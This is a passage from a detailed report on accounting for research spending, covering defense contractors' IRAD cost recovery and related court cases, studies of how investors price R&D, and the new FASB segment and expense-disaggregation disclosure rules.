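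A contractor can recover either kind of cost only if the amount is reasonable and the cost belongs to the contract under the allocation rules. It usually can't claim IRAD costs from an earlier year, with a narrow exception for products it developed at its own risk.

### From the project to the contract

Standard 420 starts from the individual project. Its basic requirements, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 9904.420-40*, and the related purchasing rules work roughly like this:

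1. The contractor keeps a separate record for each project and charges the project's costs to it, including its share of indirect costs but not general administration.
2. It adds the project costs together in a pool. Bid and proposal costs go through the same process.
3. If headquarters has a pool of its own, it passes the cost to the divisions that caused the work or benefit from it.
4. Each division spreads its pool over its contracts, usually in the same proportions as its general administration.

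Suppose a contractor spends $50 million on IRAD, and the other costs of its contracts total $1 billion. IRAD equals 5 percent of those other costs, so each contract is charged an extra 5 percent of its own costs. A contract with $200 million in costs before IRAD is charged $10 million for it, whether or not that customer has any use for the research. If government contracts account for $800 million of the $1 billion and reimburse actual costs, the government pays for $40 million of IRAD. The other $10 million is charged to commercial work, and the contractor recovers it only if its commercial prices are high enough.

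Suppose the commercial work includes $10 million of design for a customer who pays a fixed price. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what happens if the contractor relabels that design as IRAD.

| | Design charged to the commercial contract | Design charged to IRAD |
|---|---|---|
| IRAD pool | 50 | 60 |
| Cost base | 1,000 | 990 |
| IRAD as a share of the base | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| IRAD paid by the government | 40 | 48.5 |
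| Total cost of commercial work | 210 | 201.5 |

The contractor does the same work at the same total cost, but the government pays $8.5 million more because it reimburses the cost under one label but not the other. Unlike most relabelling under GAAP, this raises the company's net profit.

### Records, audits and penalties

Two Defense Department agencies do most of the checking. The Defense Contract Management Agency negotiates overhead rates with contractors, and the Defense Contract Audit Agency examines the costs behind those rates.

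A large contractor first forecasts its IRAD spending and negotiates rates to use in pricing new contracts. Within six months of the end of its financial year, it reports what it actually spent. Officials then negotiate the final rates, which determine how much the contractor recovers. This negotiation can take years if the two sides disagree.

The management agency's specialists, some of them engineers, can interview project leaders and read technical descriptions. If a contractor has many projects, they may review a sample, which typically covers most of the money. The auditors check that each project is in a Defense Department database. An official told GAO that a contractor automatically can't recover a project's cost unless it registers the project, keeps the entry up to date and marks it as complete when the project ends. The auditors also check whether the work fits the definitions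 and whether the contractor has followed Standard 420.

Government auditors examine only some costs, which they choose partly by size and partly by what looks odd, such as a sharp rise in independent research and development (IRAD) costs from one year to the next.

Between October 2014 and February 2020, the department questioned about $630 million of $14.4 billion in forecast IRAD costs and eventually removed $202 million, or 1.4 percent of the forecast. That figure leaves out later audits of actual spending, and nobody examined every project, so it isn't an error rate. It could mean that contractors are careful because they know their records may be reviewed, or that the reviews miss a good deal. Contractors often resolved questions by producing more documents, which suggests that they had records for those costs.

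If a contractor claims an unallowable cost, a court can award triple damages and civil penalties under the False Claims Act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sues Northrop Unit Over Alleged Overcharging*. Even a small cost can affect many contracts once it enters an overhead pool. In a case against Northrop Grumman that didn't concern IRAD, the Justice Department alleged that the government was charged $1.9 million in unallowable costs through rates applied to hundreds of contracts.

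### When does a contract require the work?

The most disputed words in the definition are "required in the performance of a contract", which date from 1971. Industry read them as covering only work that a contract explicitly requires. The government usually argued that they cover anything a contractor has to do to fulfil the contract, even if the contract doesn't mention it.

Newport News Shipbuilding, which built aircraft carriers and submarines for the Navy, tested the difference in the 1990s when it tried to return to commercial shipbuilding. In October 1994 it signed contracts to build four oil tankers for affiliates of Eletson, a Greek shipper, at $36 million each. It estimated that it would lose money at that price. The next year it agreed to build five more tankers of a different design for another company.

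The tankers' design wasn't finished when the yard signed these contracts. An early budget assigned 120,000 engineering hours to the first Eletson ship, but by May 1995 that had fallen to 10,000. The yard instead charged most of the design work, about $74 million, to IRAD. The Navy provided at least 85 percent of the yard's revenue in those years, so it bore most of the cost.

The yard said it was designing a class of tankers that it could sell to many customers, and that it charged changes only one customer wanted to the contracts. District judge Ellis (2003) ruled in *United States v. Newport News Shipbuilding, Inc* that this made no difference. On his reading, design work can be IRAD until a contractor signs a contract that depends on it. After that, any work needed to perform the contract belongs to the contract, even if other ships will use the same design. Otherwise, he reasoned, a contractor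 and its customer could leave the design out of a contract for the ship and pass the design cost to the government.

Ellis did not decide whether the yard had "knowingly" made false claims, as it must have done to be liable under the False Claims Act. The meaning of the rule had been disputed for decades, even within the government, and the yard had taken advice from its own lawyer and from the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. In its notes, the firm called the approach "theoretically appropriate" but warned that the government took the opposite view. A month after the ruling, before the question reached trial, the yard agreed to pay $60 million to settle the allegations, according to the Justice Department's *Northrop Grumman to Pay $80 Million for Overcharging the U.S* (2003).

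The dispute over ATK Thiokol, a maker of rocket motors, ended differently. ATK planned to upgrade a motor that it hoped to sell to several customers. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries wanted the upgraded motor for Japanese launch vehicles and was willing to pay to adapt it for those vehicles, but refused to pay for the general upgrade. ATK charged the upgrade to IRAD. A Defense Department official rejected the charge in 1999 because ATK couldn't have fulfilled the Mitsubishi contract without the upgrade.

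ATK won in the Court of Federal Claims in 2005 and again on appeal in 2010. Bryson, who wrote the appeal ruling, found the wording ambiguous and its drafting history inconclusive. In 1971 the drafters had rejected industry's request to say "specifically required", but they had also declined to add "implicitly required" when the head of GAO suggested it. Bryson then looked at bid and proposal costs, whose definition contains the same phrase. Under an official interpretation of another cost accounting standard, a proposal already counted as a contract cost only when a contract specifically required it. Bryson saw no reason to give identical words two meanings, and he applied the same test to IRAD.

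He also argued that the government's reading could make a product's first buyer pay the whole cost of developing it. That objection is good when later buyers are likely, but weaker when a contractor has one customer and only hopes for others, as Newport News did after its first tanker deal.

Bryson's reading makes it easier for contractors to shift costs through the wording of a contract, but their own accounting policies limit this somewhat. ATK's policy was to charge research directly to a contract if the contract specifically required it, paid for it, or was the only one likely to benefit. The Defense Department reviewed that policy periodically from 1990 to 1997 and accepted it. A contractor has to apply such a policy consistently, so it can't easily adopt a new one for a contract that is losing money.

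The yard might well have lost under Bryson's test too. Its contracts required it to "design, construct, equip and complete" each ship, and Ellis doubted that most of the charges would have passed even if only explicit requirements counted. Crowell & Moring's *Design Effort Explicitly Excluded From Commercial Contract Work Qualified As IR&D* (2005) compared Ellis's ruling with ATK's first victory and said the two cases showed how bad facts make bad law.

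The Federal Circuit, Bryson's court, hears appeals in contract disputes from across the country, so its reading should carry more weight than a single district judge's. But under the audit steps that GAO described ten years later, auditors still had to exclude work that was necessary to perform a contract but not mentioned in it, so a contractor that relies on the ATK ruling may still have to argue with its auditor.

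### What the audits don't test

An auditor can establish what a project cost and whether the contractor was entitled to charge for it. Neither depends on the quality of the research, so a contractor can recover the cost of a failed project as readily as that of a successful one.

The government comes closest to testing the merit of research by requiring major contractors' projects to be of "potential interest" to the Defense Department. Qualifying purposes include making US industry more competitive, so few projects seem likely to fail this test. In 2016 Congress moved further towards leaving the judgment to the contractor's chief executive, but the department had not put that change into its regulations by July 2020.

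To learn more about projects, the department began requiring major contractors in 2016 to discuss each one with a relevant official before starting it. It dropped the requirement in 2018 after companies complained about the burden.

GAO examined all 2,242 projects that contractors completed in fiscal year 2018 and found that 38 percent matched one of the Defense Department's ten technology priorities. It couldn't determine these projects' share of the money because the cost estimates in the database weren't reliable enough. The department hadn't sought to have every project match a priority, and contractors pointed out that the Army had needs that weren't on the list.

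The more serious finding was that neither the department nor the military services reviewed IRAD projects when they planned their own research, so they could pay for the same work twice or miss a gap industry had left. The database didn't record a project's full cost, its link to the priorities or how ambitious it was.

GAO also judged that 14 percent of defense projects completed from 2014 to 2018 aimed at disruptive technology, which is risky work with a large potential reward. Innovative commercial companies had told GAO they spent about 20 percent of their research money on such work. The comparison is rough because one figure is a share of projects and the other is a share of spending, and because GAO couldn't classify almost a fifth of the defense projects.

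The department agreed to improve the database, and in 2021 its research leadership endorsed new fields for priorities, costs and type of innovation. The department also agreed to review contractors' projects every year, but GAO still listed that recommendation as open in June 2026. The last progress GAO recorded was a plan to issue a revised instruction by December 2023.

One argument for leaving merit out of the audit is that if officials approved only the projects they liked, IRAD would become another form of research the department orders, and the department would lose ideas it hadn't thought of. GAO described several successful products that grew out of IRAD, including the semiconductor technology in Raytheon's latest radars. But these examples don't show what the average project achieves, and the department doesn't collect the evidence needed to determine that.

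### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the government began rewriting its purchasing rules under an executive order to include only what statute requires or sound procurement needs, as quoted in DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*. The rewritten cost rules keep the section on IRAD, according to Schwabe's *Part 31* (2025), and the regulation's March 2026 text still excludes from IRAD any work "required in the performance of a contract".

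The Defense Department has also been replacing parts of its own supplement to the regulation with class deviations, which officials apply instead of the published text. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* lists Part 231, which contains the "potential interest" test, among the replaced parts.

A defense law signed on 18 December 2025 (Klein, 2026, *The FY2026 NDAA Rewrote the Rules for Defense Contractors*) may matter more. According to PubKGroup's *A Sweeping NDAA Change Could Strip Away Decades of Cost Rules*, it exempts "nontraditional" contractors, broadly those that haven't recently worked under the full cost accounting standards, from the regulation's cost rules. The change could affect more than 90 percent of the defense industrial base, but that is presumably a share of companies rather than of spending. The ten contractors that GAO interviewed for its 2020 report received more than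 half of all IRAD reimbursements in 2018. Most of them are probably too established to qualify for the exemption, so most of the money is likely to stay under the existing checks.

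## What do investors and analysts learn from reported research spending?

Shareholders, unlike defense auditors, usually see only one total for research spending each year. Researchers have tested whether that total helps investors predict profit and judge risk, and whether share prices already reflect it.

### From yearly expenses to research capital

A single year's expense is a poor guide to how much useful research a company has, because earlier work may still be earning money. Researchers therefore estimate research capital, the part of past spending that should still be productive, by adding up several years of expenses and giving less weight to the older ones.

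Chan, Lakonishok and Sougiannis (2001), in *The Stock Market Valuation of Research and Development Expenditures*, assume that research loses a fifth of its original value each year. Their formula is:

Research capital = R₀ + 0.8R₁ + 0.6R₂ + 0.4R₃ + 0.2R₄

R₀ is this year's spending, R₁ is last year's, and so on back to four years ago. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical companies at the end of year 5. Each has spent 500 million dollars over the five years, but one has been raising its budget and the other cutting it. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

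| Year | Weight | Growing company: spent | Still counted | Shrinking company: spent | Still counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 60 | 12 | 140 | 28 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 80 | 32 | 120 | 48 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 120 | 96 | 80 | 64 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 140 | 140 | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | | **500** | **340** | **500** | **260** |

The growing company has about 30 percent more research capital because more of its spending is recent. Someone who compared only the year 5 expenses would think it had more than twice as much.

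To calculate adjusted profit by the same method, the analyst adds this year's research expense back to reported profit and subtracts a fifth of the spending in each of the previous five years. In year 6 the amount subtracted is 100 million dollars for both companies. If the growing company spends 160 million that year, its adjusted profit is 60 million higher than its reported profit. If the shrinking company spends 40 million, its adjusted profit is 60 million lower.

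(The firm in the first section's example began its yearly charge in the year of the spending. This formula begins a year later, so steady spending of 100 million dollars produces an asset of 300 million instead of 200 million.)

The adjustment can make research-heavy companies look much cheaper. In 1995, US software companies' shares traded at 51.8 times reported profit but 23.4 times adjusted profit. For drug companies, the adjustment lowered the ratio from 27.2 to 20.9. Chan and colleagues estimated that, across all listed companies that reported research, research capital equaled 29 percent of the shareholders' equity on the balance sheet, up from 11 percent in 1975.

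These estimates depend on the assumed life of research. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that five years may be too long for software and too short for drugs. If research lasted only three years, the two companies in the table would have 253 and 147 million dollars of research capital, so the growing company's lead would widen from 30 percent to more than 70 percent. The formula also values research at cost, so two drug companies that each spent 500 million dollars on the same schedule would have the same research capital even if only one of them developed drugs that work.

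### From past research to later profit

Chan and colleagues based their weights on a 1996 study by the accounting researchers Baruch Lev and Theodore Sougiannis, who estimated how quickly research paid off in different US industries. Their method worked roughly like this:

1. Take each company's operating profit and add back research, advertising and depreciation, so that the accounting treatment of those costs doesn't affect the result.
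2. Use a regression to estimate how much of that profit goes with physical assets, with advertising, and with the research spending of each earlier year.
3. See how many years pass before the link with old research fades. That is the useful life of research in the industry.
4. Work out what share of the total benefit arrives each year, and write off the same share of the cost.

Suppose an extra dollar of research is followed by 80 cents of extra profit the next year, then 60, 40 and 20 cents in the three years after that. The benefit totals two dollars, and 40 percent of it arrives in the first year, so the company should write off 40 percent of the cost in that year.

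Profitable companies can afford more research, so profit may cause research spending as well as result from it. Lev and Sougiannis tried to account for this by predicting each company's research spending from that of other companies in its industry, which its own profit shouldn't affect much. This helps, but an industry-wide boom could still raise every company's research spending and profit together.

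One study estimated that research spending has a useful life of about five to nine years, depending on the industry, and recalculated companies' accounts as if research were an asset. The recalculated profits were more closely related to share prices and returns than the reported ones, according to Kothari, Laguerre and Leone (2000), in *Capitalization versus Expensing*.

Advocates of capitalization cite this result against the FASB's 1974 claim that capitalizing research costs wouldn't help investors. The result suggests that investors treat research partly as an investment. But investors did so without seeing an asset on the balance sheet, so the result doesn't show that they would learn much more if companies capitalized the costs.

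An earlier study, *The Accounting Based Valuation of Corporate Research-and-Development*, estimated that an extra dollar of research produced an average of two dollars of profit over seven years. If the two dollars arrive in equal yearly amounts and include recovery of the original dollar, the return is about 21 percent a year. The extra dollar was also associated with five dollars of extra market value. The increase in market value was larger than the profit presumably because investors expect a company that does more research this year to keep doing it. Most of the five dollars came through the effect of research on profit, and much less through the research figure itself, so investors who watched profit closely would have picked up most of the information anyway.

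More recent data also link research spending to later profits. In *R&D, Expected Profitability, and Expected Returns*, Goyal and Wahal (2023) studied US-listed companies from 1975 to 2021, estimating research spending for those that seemed to do research but didn't report it. Companies that spent more on research relative to their industry had higher cash profits for up to three years afterwards, and for up to ten years among large companies. These are averages over a long period, so the link could have weakened towards the end.

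Mary Barth, Ken Li and Charles McClure (2023) found that US accounting figures as a group did not become less useful for explaining share prices between 1962 and 2018, although critics often argue that accounting has become less informative as companies have invested more in research, software and brands. Reported profit did become less useful, but other figures became more useful, notably those related to intangible assets. The research expense therefore seems, if anything, to matter more to investors than it used to. That may be simply because research has become a larger part of what companies do, even if the figure describes that research no better than before.

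### How uncertain is the payoff?

The FASB required companies to expense research partly because its benefits are uncertain. The benefits of a new factory are also uncertain, yet a company records the factory as an asset. Kothari and colleagues compared the two kinds of spending using more than 50,000 yearly observations of US companies from 1972 to 1992. They measured how much each company's profit varied over the following five years and related this to its spending on research, physical assets and advertising, allowing for its size and debt.

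A dollar of research spending was associated with about three times as much later variation in profit as a dollar of capital spending, but the effect was modest. Research spending equal to 10 percent of shareholders' equity, close to the sample average, raised the standard deviation of later profit (a measure of its typical spread) by about 0.7 percent of equity, compared with 0.2 percent for the same amount of capital spending. The average standard deviation was 11.5 percent of equity, so most of the variation in companies' profits has other causes.

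Immediate expensing could have produced this result mechanically, since a change in the research budget affects profit at once and in full. To rule this out, Kothari and colleagues added both research and depreciation back to later profits. The ratio grew to about five to one.

The finding was weaker when they also controlled for how much each company's share price had varied. The effect of research was then only about 50 percent larger than that of capital spending, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. They argue that share prices move because investors are uncertain about profit, so this control may remove what they wanted to measure. That is a fair point, but it means the size of the gap depends on a judgment about which controls belong in the regression.

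Kothari and colleagues declined to recommend either accounting treatment. Their evidence supports the Board's belief that research is riskier than physical investment, but someone still has to decide how risky spending can be and still count as an asset.

Research-heavy companies also have more volatile share prices. Chan and colleagues compared the fifth of companies that spent most on research relative to sales with companies that reported none. After adjusting for size, age and industry, they found that the monthly volatility of the heavy spenders' returns was about 2.2 percentage points higher, against an average of about 13 percent for companies with research. Chan and colleagues suggest that sparse disclosure may be part of the cause, in which case more detail would benefit investors. But research is risky even for fully informed investors, and the regression can't separate the effect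 of that risk from the effect of sparse disclosure.

### Do share prices already reflect research?

If share prices fully reflect a company's research, investors can't earn unusually high returns by trading on its reported research spending. Chan and colleagues tested this on companies listed on the main US exchanges. Every April from 1975 to 1995, they sorted the companies that reported research spending into five groups by how much they spent relative to sales, put the rest in a sixth group, and followed the shares for three years.

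Shares of companies with research spending returned an average of 19.65 percent a year, compared with 19.50 percent for companies without it. The heaviest spenders did about as well as the others. On average, investors seem to have priced research roughly correctly, even though the accounts didn't show it as an asset.

Chan and colleagues found a different result when they sorted companies by research spending relative to the market value of their shares. The top fifth returned 26.2 percent a year and the bottom fifth 15.1 percent. The top fifth also returned 6.1 percentage points a year more than shares of companies with similar size and book value relative to price.

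This ratio depends on the share price as well as on research. Suppose a company with a market value of one billion dollars spends 100 million on research, a ratio of 10 percent. If its shares lose half their value, the ratio doubles to 20 percent even though research spending stays the same. The top group did contain many companies whose shares had done badly. They had returned about 10 percent a year over the previous five years, half as much as companies without research.

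Chan and colleagues think investors were too pessimistic about these companies. A manager can easily raise weak profits by cutting research, so one who keeps spending probably does so because the projects look promising to people inside the company. Later profits fit this explanation, growing by about 17 percent a year over the next five years in the top group, compared with 10 percent at companies without research.

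In *Penetrating the Book-to-Market Black Box*, Lev and Sougiannis (1999) also found a link between research capital and later share returns at science-based companies. Allan Eberhart, William Maxwell and Akhtar Siddique (2004) instead studied 8,313 cases between 1951 and 2001 in which a US company unexpectedly raised its research spending by a large amount. Shareholders earned unusually high returns afterwards, and the companies' operating performance was better than expected. The test is useful because it starts from a change in research spending, whereas a high ratio of research to market value may only mean that the shares have fallen.

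### Two companies with the same budget

All these studies treat a dollar of research spending at one company like a dollar at another. *Misvaluing Innovation* (Cohen, Diether and Malloy, 2013) examines whether some companies are consistently better at research. For each company, it estimates how closely sales growth has followed earlier research spending. Suppose two companies both spend 10 percent of sales on research. If one company's sales have usually grown faster after a year of high research spending, while the other's have grown at the same rate whatever it spent, the first has the better track record even though both report the same research intensity.

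Companies with good records continued to get more out of their research, but investors seemed not to take this into account. Buying heavy spenders with good records and betting against those with poor ones would have earned about 11 percent a year more than the risk appeared to justify.

An investor could have calculated these records from published accounts, so the reported research total contains more information than people were using. But the method needs several years of data for each company. It also attributes sales growth to research when the cause may be marketing or a competitor's mistakes, and it can't show which projects worked.

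The strategy may also be hard to carry out. A reviewer for the CFA Institute (2013), commenting on an interview with Malloy, wondered whether investors ignored these companies because their shares seldom trade. In that case, an investor buying many shares would push up the price and lose much of the gain. The reviewer also questioned whether the return was more than fair compensation for the risk.

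### Mispricing or risk?

That second doubt applies to most of this research. High returns can mean that investors undervalued the shares, or that they knew the shares were risky and would buy them only at a low price. In the first case, companies with good research are probably short of capital, because their shares are worth more than investors will pay. In the second, the market is working as it should.

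Chan and colleagues looked for signs of extra risk. In months when the market did badly, the shares with the most research relative to market value lost 2.6 percent on average, measured against safe government bills, while the market lost 3.3 percent. In good months they gained more than the market. If these shares were simply riskier, they should have done worse than the market in bad months. The researchers accept that some other, unidentified risk could exist, which is hard to rule out in any study of returns.

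Goyal and Wahal offer a different explanation, based on profitability. Companies that do a lot of research often have high cash profits, and shares of companies with high cash profits tend to earn higher returns whether or not the company does research. This is hard to see with standard measures of profit because they include accruals, the accounting adjustments for money that has not yet changed hands. When Goyal and Wahal used a standard measure, shares of companies with high research spending relative to market value earned 2.7 percentage points a year more than their model predicted. The excess was statistically indistinguishable from zero when they used cash profits instead. They argue that Chan, Eberhart, Cohen and their colleagues all left expected profitability out of their calculations.

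This is a good reason to doubt that investors make a special mistake about research, but it doesn't rule out other mistakes, as Goyal and Wahal acknowledge. Investors may be slow to recognize high cash profits in general, and research-heavy companies would then be undervalued along with other companies that have high cash profits. The model also shows only that research-heavy shares behave like those of other profitable companies, not why profitable companies earn higher returns.

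Goyal and Wahal also found that estimates of research capital did not improve their predictions once they had accounted for cash profits. The choice between expensing and capitalizing may therefore matter less to an investor who picks shares on profitability than to one who compares prices with balance sheets.

### What analysts add

Professional analysts are supposed to provide some of the information that reported figures leave out. Mary Barth, Ron Kasznik and Maureen McNichols (2001) found that more analysts follow companies in research-intensive industries and companies that spend heavily on research relative to their industry. These analysts tend to cover fewer companies each, which suggests that each company takes more work.

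One interpretation is that sparse accounts create demand for people who can find out more, for example by reading patents or talking to doctors about a drug trial. Investors ultimately pay for that work. The study shows where analysts put their effort but not whether they value research correctly. Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that investors overall missed a pattern in the published figures, even though many analysts were following companies in those years.

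Companies also describe their research in words. Kenneth Merkley (2014) counted the sentences about research in US companies' annual reports and found that companies wrote more of them when their profits were weak. Merkley's evidence suggested that managers were trying to inform readers rather than distract them from a bad year. Research often contributes to low profits, so investors need to know more about it in those years. Readers can learn what a company is working on from the text, but not from the spending total. However, the text is much harder to compare between companies, and an auditor can't check a sentence about a promising project the way it can check a payroll.

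### How far one total goes

With only the yearly total, an investor can see roughly how much research a company pays for, whether the amount is rising, and how large it is relative to the business. The relative size depends on whether research is compared with sales or with market value. Drug companies rank near the top when Chan and colleagues divide research by sales, but many of them don't when it is divided by market value, because investors already put a high price on their shares. A jump in the total also needs checking, since it may come from buying a project, as when Merck bought Prometheus.

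The reported total doesn't show what the research is for. A billion dollars could pay for a new class of medicines or for slightly better versions of old ones, and the expense would be the same. The total also doesn't show how good the work is. Investors can infer some of its quality from a company's record, but only years later and only for the company as a whole, and a young company with no sales doesn't have such a record.

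All these studies also measure success by profits, sales or share prices. Research that makes a product safer could achieve what the company intended without changing any of these measures.

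## How much detail about research spending must US companies give?

Since 1974, accounting rules have required US companies to disclose a single research total, but not to break it down. Two newer Accounting Standards Updates (ASUs), which amend the FASB's codified rules, require more detail about expenses in general. ASU 2023-07 covers the costs of each part of a business, and ASU 2024-03 covers the kinds of cost behind each line of the income statement. Neither requires a company to show what its research was for.

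### What the chief executive sees

Many companies report results by segment, a part of the business that management reviews separately. According to PwC, ASU 2023-07 requires a company to disclose a segment expense that meets three conditions. The expense must be significant to the segment. The "chief operating decision maker", usually the chief executive, must regularly receive the figure or be able to compute it easily from regular reports. And the company must have subtracted the expense when calculating the segment's reported profit. Shared costs and allocated overhead can qualify as well as direct costs, according to RSM's *FASB issues final standard on segment reporting disclosures*.

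EY's *A closer look at the FASB's new segment disclosure requirements* (2024) explains that disclosure depends on the information the decision maker regularly gets. The rule has no list of required categories. If a chief executive's monthly report shows research spending for each segment, the company discloses it, but if the report shows only pay and marketing, the company discloses only those.

Whatever remains goes into "other segment items", which the company has to describe. This amount is segment revenue minus the significant expenses disclosed and segment profit (CPA Practice Advisor, 2023). Suppose a segment has revenue of 5 billion dollars and profit of 1 billion, and the company discloses production costs of 1.5 billion, research of 1.2 billion and selling costs of 0.9 billion. The other items come to 0.4 billion. If the chief executive's reports didn't show research separately,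 the other items would come to 1.6 billion, including an unspecified amount for research.

Companies with calendar fiscal years first applied the rule in their 2024 annual reports, with matching figures for 2022 and 2023, and in their quarterly reports from 2025. The rule also applies to companies with a single segment (Debevoise, 2023).

A company can also change its segments. National Law Review's *Changes in Segment Disclosure* examined 665 annual reports filed in 2026 by companies worth at least $10 billion and identified 137 changes to segment-related disclosure, including 86 in which the company changed which segments it reported. Microsoft announced in September 2026 that it would go from three segments to two and publish the revenue of Azure, its cloud business, for the first time. But Azure will share a segment with other products, so its costs and profit will remain undisclosed.

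### Alphabet's shared AI research

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has three segments: Google Services, Google Cloud and Other Bets, which covers smaller businesses such as Waymo's robotaxis. According to its *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, Alphabet manages its technical infrastructure and offices centrally and charges their cost to the segments, generally by usage, headcount or revenue.

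Alphabet treats some AI research differently. The pay of people who develop its general AI models, and the cost of the infrastructure they use, can fall under "Alphabet-level activities", which are not part of any segment. Alphabet says in its 2025 annual report that it has centralized some advanced AI research and the development of the frontier models that serve its businesses.

A company can reasonably leave the cost of developing shared AI models unallocated, since the same model may serve both search users and cloud customers. Suppose a company's cloud segment earns 10 billion dollars before any charge for shared models, which cost 8 billion to develop. If the company divides that cost by revenue, and cloud has a quarter of the revenue, the segment's profit falls to 8 billion. If it divides the cost by computing use, and cloud accounts for half, profit falls to 6 billion. Both methods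 are defensible. If the company doesn't allocate the cost, the segment reports the full 10 billion, which makes it look more profitable than it is, because it couldn't sell its AI services without the models.

ASU 2023-07 doesn't require Alphabet to disclose its shared research as a segment expense, however large the spending is and however often the chief executive looks at the figure. The research fails the standard's third test because Alphabet doesn't subtract it from any segment's profit.

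The total for Alphabet-level activities could be higher or lower than Alphabet's spending on AI research. It includes corporate initiatives such as philanthropy, but it covers only "certain" shared AI research, and the segments may do more of their own. An outsider therefore can't tell from the segment note how much Alphabet spends on developing AI models, or how it splits that money between people and computers.

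### A research line broken down by kind of cost

ASU 2024-03 approaches the problem from the other side. Research is a functional expense, which groups costs by purpose. Pay and depreciation are natural expenses, which group costs by kind. Under FASB's *Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* (2024), a company must add a table to its notes that shows how much of each functional line consists of:

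- purchases of inventory
- employee compensation
- depreciation
- amortization of intangible assets
- depletion and similar charges, mainly in oil, gas and mining

The company also includes some amounts that other rules already require it to disclose. It describes the rest in words and does not have to give a figure for each part.

The rule applies to public companies and, according to Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses*, to private ones preparing to sell shares to the public. It covers only lines on the face of the income statement, and it doesn't change those lines. When Amazon applies it to "technology and infrastructure", readers should learn how much of that line is pay and how much is depreciation, but they still won't know how much is research.

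The note might look like this for a hypothetical company that reports research expense of $10 billion in 2027 and $12 billion in 2028. The company has no inventory in its research line. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Research and development expense | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee compensation | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Depreciation | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Intangible asset amortization | 0.2 | 0.2 |
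| Other (computing services, contractors, data licences) | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| **Total** | **10.0** | **12.0** |

Without the note, a reader would see that research expense rose by 20 percent, but not that three quarters of the increase was depreciation on equipment the company had already bought. Everything except depreciation and amortization rose from 7.9 to 8.4 billion, or about 6 percent. Because depreciation is hard to cut quickly, the note also gives the reader a better idea of what research will cost in 2029.

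The "other" line is less helpful. Suppose the company's spending on rented computing fell from 3 billion dollars in 2027 to 2 billion in 2028, while its spending on contractors and data licences rose from 0.7 to 1.9 billion. The line would show only an increase of 0.2 billion, with the same description both years.

The category also depends on how the company gets its computers. If it buys them, the cost appears as depreciation. If it uses a finance lease, which works much like a purchase on credit, the cost appears as depreciation or amortization. If it buys cloud computing services instead, the cost probably falls into "other". Two laboratories that run the same experiments on the same number of processors could therefore publish quite different notes.

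Employee compensation includes bonuses and shares as well as salaries, but excludes payments to most contractors. If a company capitalizes its engineers' pay as part of an asset such as software, the cost later appears as amortization, and readers can't tell that it was pay.

The note's largest omission is the purpose of the spending. If the mix of people and equipment didn't change, the note, like the single total, would look the same whether most of the 10 billion dollars went on a new product or on fixing faults in an old one. The FASB was wary of basing the new categories on purpose. It wrote that deciding why a company incurred a cost is "subjective and can require significant judgment", whereas an engineer's salary is employee compensation whichever department is charged for it.

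That judgment still affects the note, because the company chooses which salaries to include in the research line before breaking it down. The note may at least make relabelling easier to spot, because readers can see whether pay in particular has moved from one line to another.

### Was the extra detail worth the cost?

Investors had long wanted something like this. In 2010, a joint draft by the FASB and the IASB would have required companies to break functional expenses down by kind where that helped investors forecast cash flows. Users of accounts liked the detail, companies objected to the cost, and the FASB dropped the project. It started a narrower one in 2017, then voted five to two to pause it, according to Cooley PubCo (2024), and resumed it in February 2022 after investors asked again. By June 2024 the Board supported it unanimously, CFO Dive reported.

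The investors argued mainly that a line mixing wages, materials and depreciation is hard to forecast, because these costs respond differently to inflation or a fall in sales. They also said that natural categories are easier to compare, because companies define functions such as administration differently. Some wanted the FASB to go further and require a full breakdown, including energy costs.

Companies replied that their accounting systems weren't built to provide this detail. When one department charges another for shared services, the split between wages and other expenses may be lost by the time head office combines the accounts. A company that has bought several others may have several accounting systems that sort expenses differently. Many companies also said they had no use for the information themselves, and some said investors rarely asked about it. The argument about investors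 resembles the one Amazon made to the SEC and is weak for the same reason.

The complaint about systems deserves more weight, but it has limits. The project-level form for the research credit covers fewer costs, so the work isn't the same. Still, the form suggests that many companies can produce such figures when a tax saving depends on them. It also has an entry for computer rental, which the investors' note lacks.

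GAAP requires more detail from not-for-profit organizations than from businesses. They must show all their expenses both by kind and by function, including their major programs. The FASB considered a similar full breakdown for businesses but rejected it after companies repeatedly said the cost would be prohibitive.

The Board addressed concerns about cost mostly by narrowing the requirement. It chose a short list of categories, let companies use reasonable estimates instead of tracing every transaction, and dropped a proposed category for manufacturing costs that companies had found unworkable. It also exempted private companies and didn't require anyone to reconstruct figures for earlier years. With those changes, the Board concluded that the benefits justified the costs, though it admitted it couldn't measure either objectively. Board member Fred Cannon told CFO Dive that compliance "isn't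 going to be cheap" for many firms.

The conclusion seems reasonable for pay and depreciation, which are large at almost every company. It is harder to judge for the amounts left in "other". A rule requiring a figure for any large item in that category would have revealed spending on rented computing, but the Board chose to require a written description instead to save companies money.

### The dates, and the pressure to move them

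ASU 2024-03 applies to annual periods beginning after 15 December 2026 and to interim periods beginning after 15 December 2027. A company with a calendar year must first include the note in its annual report for 2027, which comes out in early 2028, and then in its quarterly reports from 2028. The FASB amended the wording in January 2025, without delaying the rule, because some companies with other year ends could have read it as requiring a quarterly note first.

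Some companies have asked for a delay. At a FASB roundtable on 27 May 2026, Boeing's head of accounting policy said the company needed a lot of time to find out what it could extract from its transaction records, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Businesses Struggle With Corporate Expense Reporting Timeline* (2026). Eight days later, the FASB's chair, Richard Jones, told a conference that there was no deferral and that companies should work towards the deadline, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accounting Leader Reiterates Corporate Expense Rules Deadline* (2026). Deloitte's guide, updated on 30 September 2026, still gave the original dates.

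In May 2026 the SEC separately proposed letting public companies file reports every six months instead of every quarter, according to Mondaq's *Q2 2026 Accounting Advisory Guide* (2026). Companies that chose to do so would presumably publish the tables in their notes less often.

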